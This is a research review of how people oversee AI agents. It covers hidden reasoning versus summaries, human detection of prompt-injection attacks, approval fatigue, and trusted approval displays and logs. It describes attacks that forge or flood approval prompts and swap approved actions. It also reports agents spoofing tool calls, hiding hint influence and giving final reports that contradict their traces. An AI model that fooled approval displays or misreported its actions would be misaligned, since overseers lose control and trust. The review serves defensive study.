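The full reasoning often contains more evidence than the part a user sees. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* compares models' full reasoning with their final answers after misleading hints. A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. The 87.5% figure is much higher than Chen's 25%, but the studies used different models, and a keyword search may count a passing mention that doesn't admit any influence. Even so, a user who sees only the answer would miss most of the acknowledgements.

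Asking a model afterwards what influenced its answer may not reveal those influences. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* examines cases in which something in the reasoning affects the answer, and reports that models do not acknowledge it.

Anthropic and OpenAI normally give API users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) contains a rare direct comparison of the two. For Claude models, the full reasoning was about five times as long as the summary. The researchers also read 33 summaries (18 from Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol) alongside the full reasoning for math competition problems.

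One summary covered only the end of the reasoning, where the model was deciding how to format its answer, and contained no mathematics. In nine of the 18 Opus cases, the answer appeared in the full reasoning before the working. The model may have recognized a published problem, or it may have guessed and then checked. A summary that presented only the working would mislead the reader about how the model reached its answer.

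The researchers think a cheaper, less capable model writes the summaries, which would explain some of the faults. If so, the user is reading one model's summary of another model's account of its reasoning. Either model can leave something out, and the user can't tell which one did.

This comparison is too small to show how often summaries mislead people. It covered only mathematics, kept only cases where the recovered text closely matched the length the provider had reported, and didn't involve an attacker. Nobody appears to have tested how often a summary omits the one sentence in the full reasoning that mentions a suspicious instruction, which a supervisor would most need to see.

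### Planted claims in the model's usual tone

An attacker can exploit this by planting a false claim where a model will read it. If the model repeats the claim, the user receives it from an assistant they already trust, in the same tone as its correct answers. In demonstrations, OpenAI's Atlas browser presented false claims from a cloaked page as fact, and Microsoft's Copilot reproduced a fake security alert as if it were Copilot's own message. Neither demonstration measured how confident the model was or whether users believed the output.

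The experiment on models' own answers suggests that a claim could become harder to correct once a model repeats it. The researchers chose the answers and placed them in the model's side of the conversation, so a model could be overconfident in an answer it hadn't come up with. A model might also become overconfident in a claim that it copied from a planted page and repeated in its reply. If so, asking the model whether it is sure would be a poor check. But this is an inference, because the experiment used quiz answers, not text planted in outside material. The effect was also very small in one of the six models when it gave its confidence as a percentage.

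The hint tests are closer to a real attack because in both cases someone adds text to what the model reads, the text changes the answer, and the reasoning may not mention it. A planted sentence might therefore change which supplier an assistant recommends while the displayed reasoning covers only price and delivery times. The tests support the general mechanism, but they used exam questions with hints that the researchers had written into the prompt, so they don't establish how often the same thing happens when an agent reads a hostile web page.

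Automated systems may be exposed as well. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that when several models work in sequence, stated confidence can determine whether the system acts, asks the user or stops. Suppose a company's software asks a person to review a payment only when the model's stated confidence is below 80%. Meyer and colleagues found that harmless rewording could move some answers across that threshold. An attacker might be able to do the same with text in an invoice, but that study did not include hostile wording.

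Meyer and colleagues recommend checking an answer against an outside source when the model's confidence is low, rather than treating high confidence as evidence that the answer is true. Asking the model to try again is a weaker check. In their test, DeepSeek repeated four of its nine mistakes in all three additional attempts. If a planted page caused the mistake and is still in the conversation, the model would probably repeat the mistake.

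## How often people notice a false display

A false display does less harm if the reader notices that something is wrong. Checkmarx's trial with developers couldn't show how often people notice, but other studies have measured this for agents' finished work and for approval prompts. The rates are mostly low, though they depend heavily on what people could check and whether anything made them look.

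### The HAT-Lab experiment

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with AI agents that attacks had turned against them. Each participant did three of nine realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, on a test platform the researchers built called HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory). Five of the attacks corrupted the agent's input through instructions planted in documents, code or web pages. Three corrupted its memory, and one corrupted a tool it used to act.

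Each participant received one of three kinds of warning. One group saw a disclaimer once, at the start. A second saw a small icon and a reminder beside every reply. In the third, a dialog interrupted the work when the agent produced suspicious output, and the participant had to acknowledge it before continuing.

The questionnaire for each task asked whether the participant had noticed anything unusual or questionable. Li and colleagues counted an answer of "Yes" or "Unsure" as perceiving the attack, which is a generous standard because a vague doubt is enough. To count as identifying the attack, the participant also had to describe correctly how it worked. This standard is strict, because someone could catch and correct a wrong result without realizing that an attacker had caused it.

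| Warning | Perceived the attack | Technical professionals | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer at the start | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Reminder beside every reply | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Alert that interrupts the work | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

The study is best known for finding that 8.6% of participants perceived an attack and 2.7% correctly identified one. The 8.6% applies only to the group with the opening disclaimer, and the 2.7% apparently does too. Across all three groups, 14.1% perceived an attack. The paper contrasts the 2.7% with 17.2% for the interrupting alert. It calls both figures perception rates in that passage, but the 17.2% is presumably an identification rate, like the 2.7%.

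The 8.6% also seems to be a share of tasks rather than people. Another table lists 85 of the 303 participants, or 28%, as having perceived an attack. The paper also gives inconsistent group sizes, with about 100 people per group in the text but 183, 60 and 60 in the tables. Only the sizes in the tables produce the overall rate of 14.1%.

Every task included an attack, so nobody knows how often participants would have reported something odd when nothing was wrong. This matters most for the interrupting alert, because a dialog that appears when output is suspicious could lead people to answer "Unsure" even if they had found nothing themselves.

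### What participants could have checked

A participant who misses an attack may have ignored the evidence or never had any. The researchers' descriptions of the nine attacks suggest that the evidence varied widely.

| Task | What the agent did | What could have revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing cover letters | Spelled "University" the German way | The letter itself |
| Choosing a job candidate | Exaggerated one candidate's qualifications | The candidate's CV |
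| Writing a medical report | Gave a patient a falsely high depression score | The patient's answers, added up again |
| Judging a candidate's code | Misjudged the code's quality | The comments in the code, which held the planted text |
| Researching a question | Invented its citations | The cited sources |
| Adding a software package | Recommended a malicious package with a plausible name | A separate search for the package |
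| Booking appointments and travel | Copied medical details into a flight booking | The "special requirements" field |
| Answering email | Sent private data to the attacker, then deleted the messages | Very little once the messages were gone |
| Comparing ride prices | Added $10 to a competitor's fare | A price from another source |

In most of these tasks, a careful person had something to check, but checking often meant redoing work they had delegated to the agent, and few people did it. Participants who saw only the opening disclaimer noticed 6.3% of the attacks in the cover-letter task and 9.8% in the research task. The rates were similar for ride prices (7.9%) and email (9.3%), where there was far less to check.

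The interrupting alert raised perception to 40% for cover letters and 50% for research, but only to 15% for both ride prices and email. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking. A simpler explanation, judging from the attacks, is that people who stopped to look at the email or ride task had little to find. The samples are small (about 20 people per task in the alert group, if the tables are right), but if the alert had merely made people say "Unsure", all four rates should have risen by similar amounts.

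These results apply best to work that a person receives from an agent and could verify with some effort. They are weaker evidence of whether people would catch the same attacks in an approval prompt or a trace. The alert's success also depends on software first recognising the output as suspicious, which a real attacker would try to prevent.

### Why people missed the attacks

From participants' comments and behaviour, Li and colleagues describe six ways in which people fail to notice:

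- *Task-focused tunneling*: they concentrate on the job and have no attention left for security. Only 24% noticed the opening disclaimer.
- *Partial verification*: they check the first few results and trust the rest.
- *Utility override*: they accept a risk because the agent is so useful.
- *Transparency preference*: they take a security warning as a sign that the system is well made.
- *Algorithmic adherence*: they assume that an agent that performs well is also safe.
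- *Vigilance degradation*: they check less after good experiences.

The researchers think these habits reinforce one another, as people who find AI useful check it less and then come to trust it completely. That sequence is plausible, but the evidence for it is mainly quotations from different people. The fourth habit is a problem for designers because participants who missed an attack often trusted AI more afterwards, and the stronger warnings made this more common. One participant said that the alerts had "improved my overall sense of safety".

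Technical professionals did slightly worse than other participants under every warning. In the task with the malicious software package, they perceived none of the attacks, compared with 8.1% for the others. Li and colleagues call this the "expert's paradox" and suggest that experts judged the quality of the agent's work but assumed its process was sound. The overall gaps are only three or four percentage points, in groups of 21 to 69 professionals, so they could be due to chance. The evidence on education is stronger. People with a master's degree or doctorate perceived 4.6% of attacks, compared with 10.7% for those with less education. At the least, experts were no better at perceiving attacks, which is a problem for companies that rely on specialists to review an agent's work.

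People who had rated themselves good at spotting AI errors did no better than less confident people, perceiving 8.0% of attacks against 8.9%. People who put little trust in the agent's output during a task perceived 23.2%, against 7.0% for the rest. The paper presents this scepticism as a predictor of success, but it could equally be a result, since a person who has just noticed something strange will naturally report less trust.

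The researchers also describe an "awareness-action gap". Participants rated the attack on the medical report as the most serious, at 4.33 out of 5, yet perceived it only 7.3% of the time. However, the sample questionnaire explains the attack before asking how serious it is. The ratings may therefore reflect what people thought after learning about the attack, rather than a danger they recognised and ignored.

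### Watching an agent on a manipulative website

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied a related problem, in which an agent with an honest display used deceptive websites. Each site contained a *dark pattern*, a design that steers people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone and oversaw Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, on eight others. They oversaw it by watching a recording, which they could pause, allow to continue, or skip if they disagreed with the agent.

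| Trick on the website | Avoided when alone | Avoided when overseeing |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful setting already selected | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| A confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| An extra item slipped into the shopping cart | 70.0% | 100.0% |
| Pressure to disclose personal data | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Important information in disguise | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Misleading claims about other people's choices | 100.0% | 90.9% |
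| Registration that only seemed compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

The paper's text says oversight helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its results show improvement in ten, no change in four where everyone had already avoided the trick, and a decline in two. With around a dozen people per result, each decline may come from only one or two people.

The agent itself probably accounts for some of the improvement. In earlier tests without a supervisor, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 tricks and stopped to ask about the other five. The participants were also cautious, often ending a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. Ending a task avoids a trick even if nobody notices it, but in everyday use it would also stop some harmless work.

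People noticed manipulation slightly less often when they were overseeing the agent, reporting none in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Tang and colleagues attribute this to *attentional tunneling*, in which participants followed the agent's chosen path and ignored the rest of the page, including the products it had not selected. One said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." The interface made this worse by showing the agent's plan in one panel and its actions in another. Eight people described switching between the two and often missing actions, and 13 had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

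Participants almost always examined an action when the agent asked them to confirm it, such as before placing an order. But they saw these requests only occasionally, whereas a coding agent can make dozens a day.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that approval fatigue, the habit of skimming prompts, builds up over time. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous and each took 20 seconds to read properly, a developer would have to spend more than five hours reading for each dangerous prompt. The habit is easy to understand, because approving quickly saves time and nearly always turns out well.

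Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. A better test is how often they refuse commands they should refuse.

In an Anthropic test with 1,053 paid professional testers, one permission prompt partway through each coding session showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of those who saw it early in the session refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

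These testers missed a dangerous command that they could have read on the screen. But they were working in a test environment and had less to lose than they would with their own files. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing at random. If the people who got through 50 prompts were also the fastest clickers, fatigue would explain only part of the drop. The company also had a commercial interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands.

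Many users have stopped seeing some or all of the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% have used a mode that bypasses them or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, in which 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share for individual types ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review.

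Knowing about the danger didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavier users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions.

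A similar change shows up over months of code review. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' proposed changes to public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. The approval rate for code written by people fell over the same period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

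Approving more of the agents' code would be sensible if the code was getting better, but Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality. They favour habituation as the explanation because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most, but better code would need fewer comments too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

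### Careless people or uninformative screens

These results support two explanations. People may not be paying attention, or the screen may show them nothing useful. Two of the results are good evidence of inattention. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers approved dangerous commands that were in plain view. In the HAT-Lab results, people shown only a disclaimer rarely noticed even a strange spelling in a letter they had requested.

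Even people who are looking for deception often miss it. In a game described in *RogueAI* (2026), players questioned AI agents to pick out the deceptive one. They were right in 235 of 415 sessions (56.6%), when guessing would have given about 50%. Asking more questions did not clearly help. The players either lacked the evidence to find the deception or didn't know how to get it.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Some described actual damage, and others described attacks or flaws that had been demonstrated. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the reported cases. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative. Some cases involved both, since the two figures add up to more than 105.

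The people in the 80 cases had turned the prompts off, so they had none to misread. Zhong and colleagues say that users accept this risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In the 31 other cases, careful reading might not have helped. One prompt showed the name of a setup script but not the code inside it. In another example, the user asked Codex to replace one word in a file, and the prompt showed a dense line of chained commands.

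Among the reports that recorded whether and when people noticed the harm, people noticed immediately in 83%, later in 10%, and not at all in 8%. These figures almost certainly overstate how often people notice, since users can only report damage they have found. The unnoticed cases came from security researchers and typically involved theft of passwords or keys.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. Some request permission without identifying the action.

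People do better when they can understand the request. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested people from outside the software industry on a simulated day of errands. One group of 34 approved or refused each of 18 actions. The prompts described each action accurately in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and the group refused those 59.6% of the time. Most of the group approved one of the seven, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. They refused each of the other six, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling, between 65% and 79% of the time.

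The contrast with the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment may not be due only to the wording of the prompts. Yan's participants answered just 18 prompts, more than a third of which deserved some suspicion, so they had little opportunity to form a habit of approving. Claude Code's own users are also more selective about some questions than others, rejecting 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach, but the rejections show that the same people will read a proposal and object to it.

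Field research on web browsers found that the design of a security warning changes how often people heed it, so when people ignore warnings, the design is partly the cause. But browsers usually show a warning because they have detected a specific problem, while AI agents often ask for approval during routine work. Redesigning agents' approval prompts may therefore help less than redesigning browser warnings did, unless the prompts also become rarer.

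The two explanations also reinforce each other. A developer who reads ten prompts and can't tell from any of them what will happen will probably skim the eleventh, even if it is clear. An attacker can exploit inattention by waiting until late in a long session, or exploit unclear prompts by choosing an action whose prompt looks harmless. Training people to read more carefully might help against the first attack but not the second.

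## Building displays the agent cannot falsify

Even a careful reader can't judge an action from a description that an attacker controls. Several research groups have therefore built approval systems around a *trusted renderer*, a component that the agent cannot influence, which reads the action directly and shows it to the person. Others have worked on records that people can check after the agent has finished.

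### Four conditions for an honest approval

In June 2026, Weng proposed a property called *Consent Integrity*, which adapts "what you see is what you sign" to agents. A system has this property if every consequential action meets four conditions:

- *Truthful rendering*: a trusted component works out the description from the action and ignores the agent's account of it.
- *Coverage*: the description includes every fact that matters for security, such as a network destination, the reading of a password file, a permanent deletion or a write outside the project.
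- *Trusted path*: the description and the answer travel over a channel that the agent cannot draw on, cover or answer.
- *Binding*: no other action can run under the approval.

Each of these conditions has failed in a real product. Checkmarx forged the description, Wiz found prompts that didn't mention a write outside the project, Weizman's script answered the prompts itself, and Kumar swapped a transfer after the administrator approved it. Weng leaves aside the separate question of whether people understand an accurate description.

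Hardware wallets meet similar conditions for payments, but agents are harder because an attacker may control the model that normally explains the agent's actions. A trusted renderer can't rely on that explanation, so it has to observe low-level events, such as a program starting, a file changing or a connection opening, and interpret them for the person.

No software can interpret every action. Inspecting a compiled program before it runs, for instance, may reveal little. Weng therefore defines a weaker version of the property, which a real system could achieve. The renderer must show every relevant fact that its analysis can establish and label anything it can't classify as *uninspectable*. This is meant to prevent a *silent approval bypass*, in which a dangerous action runs although the display showed neither the danger nor the *uninspectable* label.

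### The prototype on a harmless command

Weng's prototype is about 500 lines of code. To see how it works, suppose a coding agent writes a short script that raises a session timeout from 30 to 60 minutes, then asks permission to run it, summarizing it as "Update settings".

The prototype treats the summary as untrusted text and works from the command. It removes padding and decodes anything the agent has encoded, which leaves this command unchanged. It then looks for security-relevant facts. The command only runs a script, so the prototype also uses the analysis it made of the script's contents when the agent saved the file. The script changes one number in one project file. It doesn't contact the network, start other programs or write outside the project, so the prototype lets it run without a prompt.

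Small changes to the example would produce a prompt. If the script also edited a file outside the project, the prompt would list that edit regardless of the summary. If the agent had downloaded the script, the prompt would include a warning that the command runs code from the internet. If the command ran a compiled program of unknown origin instead, the prompt would label the program uninspectable. When the user approves an action, the prototype stores a hash of it and won't use that approval to run anything with a different hash. The prototype blocked all three swaps in Weng's tests.

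The prototype tracks only approximately where files come from. If the agent builds a program with a trusted tool, the prototype treats the result as trusted without checking every outside component that went into it. The problem Hossen described, in which an approved file stays the same while the files it depends on change, can therefore still occur.

The prototype lacks two essential parts. It has no sandbox to force the agent's actions through it, as a real product would need, so an agent that found another way to run a command would escape both the truthful description and the binding. It also has no trusted path, so nothing protects the prompt on its way to the person or the answer on its way back. Weng specifies both parts but assumes they are in place for the tests, which use a small program as the dishonest agent.

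### One list behind both error rates

Weng tested the analysis on commands from two public collections. GTFOBins, a catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs, provided 1,330 commands using 478 programs. The tldr-pages collection, which contains examples of normal use, provided 28,798 commands for 6,503 tools.

| What the prototype did | Known abuses | Normal commands |
|---|---|---|
| Let the command pass without a prompt | 10.0% | 4.1% |
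| Prompted and named a specific danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| Prompted and called the command uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |

Both the missed abuses and the needless prompts depend on a single list of trusted tools. The prototype lets a command from a listed tool run without a prompt if it finds no danger, and marks most commands from other tools uninspectable. All 133 abuses that passed without a prompt used a trusted tool. Most of the normal commands marked uninspectable were marked only because their tool was not on the list.

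Some text editors can start other programs. If an editor is on the list of programs exempt from prompts, an attacker may be able to use it to start another program without triggering one. Leaving the editor off the list means the user gets a prompt for every ordinary edit. A longer list therefore reduces needless prompts but lets more abuses through.

The 10.0% somewhat overstates the immediate danger. Of the 133 abuses, 85 wrote to temporary folders, which the prototype doesn't count as outside the project, and eight were harmless basic operations such as creating a folder. Another 19 wrote project files that would matter only if a later command used them. The remaining 21 were real blind spots, including the editor trick.

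On the other hand, the prototype showed a prompt for 90% of abuses, which makes the analysis look better than it is. About two-thirds of those abuses received only the uninspectable label, which the prototype applied even more often to normal commands. Users learn very little from a warning that appears on 87% of everyday work, and it is likely to cause approval fatigue. Prompts that named a specific danger were more useful because they were more than three times as common for abuses as for normal commands.

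Extending the prototype to recognise more writes outside the project and more attempts to read passwords or keys reduced the silent passes from 15.0% to 10.0%. But Weng argues that a component that only reads commands before they run can't avoid the trade-off, and that avoiding it would probably require watching what programs do as they run.

Weng also wrote a small set of 22 test attacks, and the prototype caught them all. An earlier version had also caught all of Weng's own examples but let through common abuses of trusted tools, so a perfect score on attacks chosen by a system's designer deserves some suspicion.

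### An approval card for web browsers

*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to agents that use a web browser. The task is easier there in one respect, because software can read a web form's fields without decoding a command.

Suppose a user asks an agent to save a bank transfer as a draft. The page has a button labelled "Save draft", but the form behind it sends 5,000 to a stranger. An approval prompt that copies the button's label would ask whether to save a draft. The Verifiable Action Card reads the form, including its hidden fields, and shows that the action is a transfer, with the real recipient and amount. It also warns that the user's request mentioned neither.

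The browser draws the card in its own interface, where the web page can't alter it, and makes "Deny" the most prominent button. A page could still change the recipient after the user approves, so the software rereads the recipient and amount as the form leaves the browser and blocks the form if either has changed.

The researchers tested the card in 13 attacks and 11 ordinary tasks, using several models. The attacks succeeded in 78% of trials with no approval step, 72% with a prompt that repeated the page's label, and none with the card. The agents completed 78% of the ordinary tasks with the card and 80% with no approval step.

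A program played the user and refused every action that the card marked as high risk, so the zero mainly shows that the software recognised the attacks. Irshad and colleagues also wrote both the attacks and the rules for recognising them. The 72% depends on similar assumptions, because the simulated user judged the ordinary prompt only by its label.

The card shows the destination, recipient, amount and any file to upload, but not the text of a message. An attacker who changed an email's text but not its recipient might not trigger a warning.

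### Binding a complete tool call

Kodathala and colleagues built a more general system called ASU (Agent Step-Up), which covers every argument of a tool call. They borrowed part of the idea from European payment rules, which require the code that authorises a remote payment to be tied to a particular amount and payee.

ASU runs on a separate computer from the agent. When the agent requests a sensitive action, ASU converts the call to a standard form, hashes it and stores it. The agent receives only a reference number. The user opens an approval page on their phone, where ASU shows a card generated from the stored call. To approve it, the user unlocks a *passkey*, a cryptographic key held on the phone, which signs a message containing the hash. ASU then runs the stored call once. If the agent submits different arguments after approval, ASU rejects them.

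The signature also leaves a record that an outsider can verify using the user's public key. Kodathala and colleagues found no such record in any of the ten toolkits and products they audited.

The card is designed to resist the tricks used on other prompts. It shows invisible characters, shortens long runs of blank space and lists every recipient. It also separates names chosen by the agent from the card's own labels, and puts the agent's explanation in a collapsed box marked as untrusted.

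In one example, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent adds a blind copy to another address. The agent's description mentions only the boss, but the card names both recipients. The researchers showed each version to 15 language models, since some products already use a model to approve actions. All 15 approved the email when shown the description and refused it when shown the card.

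Across all the attacks in that experiment, the models refused 30% when judging from the agent's description and 98% when judging from the card. With the card, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, compared with none with the description. In most of those refusals, the model objected to placeholder text the researchers had used in place of real messages, so models may refuse fewer harmless requests in practice.

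Other tests used simulated people to measure what each part of ASU contributes. When approvals were not tied to a particular action, an agent could always swap the arguments or reuse an old approval. Binding each approval to one action prevented both, but it doesn't help if the person approves a false description. In 609 test cases with false descriptions, the simulated approver compared the display with the task. 54% of attacks got through when the agent wrote the display, and 3% when ASU did. That 3% consisted of actions that ASU's policy allowed without asking for approval.

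A simulated approver who believed the agent's explanation whenever it appeared let through 54% of the attacks with the card, the same as with the other display. Removing the explanation from the card reduced the figure to 5%. The 15 language models did about equally well with and without the explanation, so the benefit of removing it depends on who reads the card.

Leaving out details of the action also let more attacks through. In tests with honest descriptions, 20% of attacks got past a display showing only the payee and amount, compared with 6% for the full card. This is a reason to be cautious about the Verifiable Action Card's shorter list of fields.

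In the tests, a card on the agent's own computer worked as well as one on the phone, apart from a few differences caused by an option to approve similar actions in future. This is expected, because the main reason to use a second device is that an attacker might control the computer's screen, and the tests never allowed that.

| Design | Source of the description | Where the person answers | What the approval covers |
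|---|---|---|---|
| Weng's prototype | The command and any script it runs | A trusted path, which Weng assumes | The exact action |
| Verifiable Action Card | The web form about to be sent | The browser's own interface | The main fields, such as recipient and amount |
| ASU | The complete tool call | A page on the user's phone | Every argument |

Kodathala and colleagues also used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols mathematically, to prove that only actions the user has approved can run under ASU. The proof assumes that the user decides from the trusted part of the card, that only the phone's owner can register the first passkey, and that the approval page shows the same action that the phone signs. Tamarin found an attack whenever the researchers dropped one of these assumptions. The assumption about the page is a weakness compared with a hardware wallet, because a passkey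 signs its message without displaying it. An attacker who controlled the page could show the user one action and have them sign another.

Flooding, in which an agent sends one request after another until the person accepts a bad one, also remained a problem. ASU limits how many requests an agent can send and locks the agent out after three refusals, but flooding still succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials with a simulated person. The researchers could check seven toolkits for a request limit, and none had one. In five of them, one response from the model could create 20 pending approvals.

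### Records the agent does not write

People need a reliable record of actions that run without approval. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found spoofed tool calls in some transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, so a record that an agent can write to is not independent.

Yang and colleagues placed their file monitor outside the agents' environment for this reason, and it showed that some final reports were false. Such a monitor shows what happened, but someone still has to decide whether the agent's actions were acceptable.

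Hao and Tan (2026), in *MCP Pitfall Lab*, automate part of that decision. Their test system records each tool call, including its arguments and result. A *validator*, a small program with a fixed rule, then checks the record and the final state of the data, and doesn't count the agent's account of the run as evidence. A rule might, for example, forbid sending private email to an address the attacker controls.

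The researchers tested agents that handled email, documents and cryptocurrency prices. The validators confirmed a successful attack in 31.9% of 2,579 completed runs. All four models were old OpenAI models, so this rate is a poor guide to current agents. A smaller set of 19 runs shows why the researchers ignored the agents' reports. The agent's account differed from the trace in 12 of them, including every run in which it took a high-impact action such as sending a message.

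Testing outcomes also revealed a problem that a code scanner missed. Hao and Tan added safeguards to the tools until the scanner found no more faults. In follow-up tests, attacks succeeded less often against the email and cryptocurrency tools, but their success rate against the document tools rose from 8.3% to 25.0%. That comparison used only 36 runs, so the increase could be chance, but it does not support the scanner's clean result.

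A validator can also give false reassurance. In one email run, it correctly reported no violation, because the rule covered only the attacker's address and the message had not gone there. But the trace showed that the agent had posted the full contents of several emails to a messaging service. A user who saw only the validator's result would not have learned about the disclosure.

The tools, recorder and validators ran in the same program, which is convenient for a laboratory. A company that expected hostile tools would need to keep its recorder and validators where those tools couldn't reach them.

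### Linking claims to evidence

An independent record may still be too long for anyone to read. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that lets a reviewer start with a claim and work back to the evidence for it.

LEDGER runs alongside an agent and copies its messages, tool calls and results. Ordinary software sorts these into records, each linked to the original transcript. A language model then groups the records into pieces of work and adds labelled links between them. A link might show that a command produced a table, that a test checked a change, or that a result supports a claim. A reviewer who doubts a claim can follow the links and open the original records.

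In one demonstration, Codex added a function to a software library, and its final status mentioned one passing test run. LEDGER showed two stages of testing. Codex first tested the function's main behaviour, then checked how similar functions dealt with missing data, added a safeguard and tested it. A reviewer could see which part of the function each test supported. In the other demonstration, an analysis of air-quality data, LEDGER showed that the first script had failed and linked the failure to the later repair.

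The links are less reliable than the records underneath because the model matches claims to supporting evidence. Kim and colleagues warn that these matches can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, and describe the result as an aid to review. They did not measure how often the links were correct, which is a concern because Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had to abandon a similar comparison made by a language model. A wrong link would create a new display gap by making an unsupported claim seem supported.

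LEDGER also depends on Codex's own transcript and on hooks that may miss some tool calls, and organising that evidence doesn't make it more independent.

Ordinary software can check some claims without a language model. If an agent claims in its final report that it read 100 files, the software can count the files the agent opened and print the number beside the claim. This would expose many of the overclaims in OverclaimBench. Kim and colleagues want future versions of their tool to track file reads, edits and test runs directly where possible.

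### Simpler repairs

Developers can close several of the gaps in current products with much less work. For example, they can show where a symbolic link really leads, as Wiz advised. If the linked file is outside the project, the prompt should look very different from one for a routine edit.

The software also has to check that the link still leads to the same file when it writes. Kodathala and colleagues tested an attacker who changed the link after approval. The attack always succeeded when the approval was not tied to the action, and never when it was. ASU can check where a link leads only when it carries out the action on its own computer, so for most coding agents the check belongs in the harness on the user's machine.

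Products can also show people exactly what the model receives. For an image, they can show a preview of the version the software has shrunk, as Trail of Bits suggested. For text, they can mark invisible characters and state how much blank space the software has cut.

The standard MCP software for Python leaves this to the application. When Kodathala and colleagues used it to send a question from a server to a user, it passed on, unaltered, 400 blank characters and a character that reverses the direction of text. By contrast, the approval card in OpenClaw, an agent that can run commands on a user's computer, already reveals invisible characters and limits the length of the text.

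An agent should write to the disk only after the user has approved the change. Amazon Q and Windsurf, which wrote before approval in the Wiz tests, could have kept the proposed text in memory and shown it to the user from there.

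## Which interfaces help people oversee agents

A trusted renderer can make the screen accurate, but a person still has to find the important fact and act on it. Researchers have tested whether people do this when they check an agent's finished work and when they approve its actions one at a time.

### Checking finished work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an experimental Microsoft Research agent that can browse the web, run code and handle files. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. Magentic-UI showed them its plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

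In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. Adding a pizza to an online shopping cart went wrong in one of nine completed attempts, and collecting tuna recipes went wrong in five of 10. The third task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of those, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them ended up with the right figure.

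The pizza mistake was a display gap, because the log listed three items added to the cart when the cart contained only two, and the participant believed the log. More often, the evidence was on the screen but people didn't get to it. They found the text and screenshots repetitive, and several checked beyond the final answer only if something in it seemed odd. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

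The second study tested three shorter displays, with the full trace still available beside them. Participants judged whether an agent's answer was right.

| Design | What it showed | Wrong answers judged correctly | All answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main steps in order | 39% | 57% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A short written justification linked to screenshots | 52% | 63% | 6.5 minutes |
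| Specification | A checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 77% | 8.7 minutes |

Each design was tested on its own three tasks, so some of the difference between designs may be because some tasks were harder. The participants' explanations are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable, and a flowchart shows little else. An agent can visit the right websites in the right order and still misread a page. The list of assumptions instead directed attention to details such as a museum price that assumed the family would bring no guests.

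For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full trace and the screenshots. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the ordinary Magentic-UI display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

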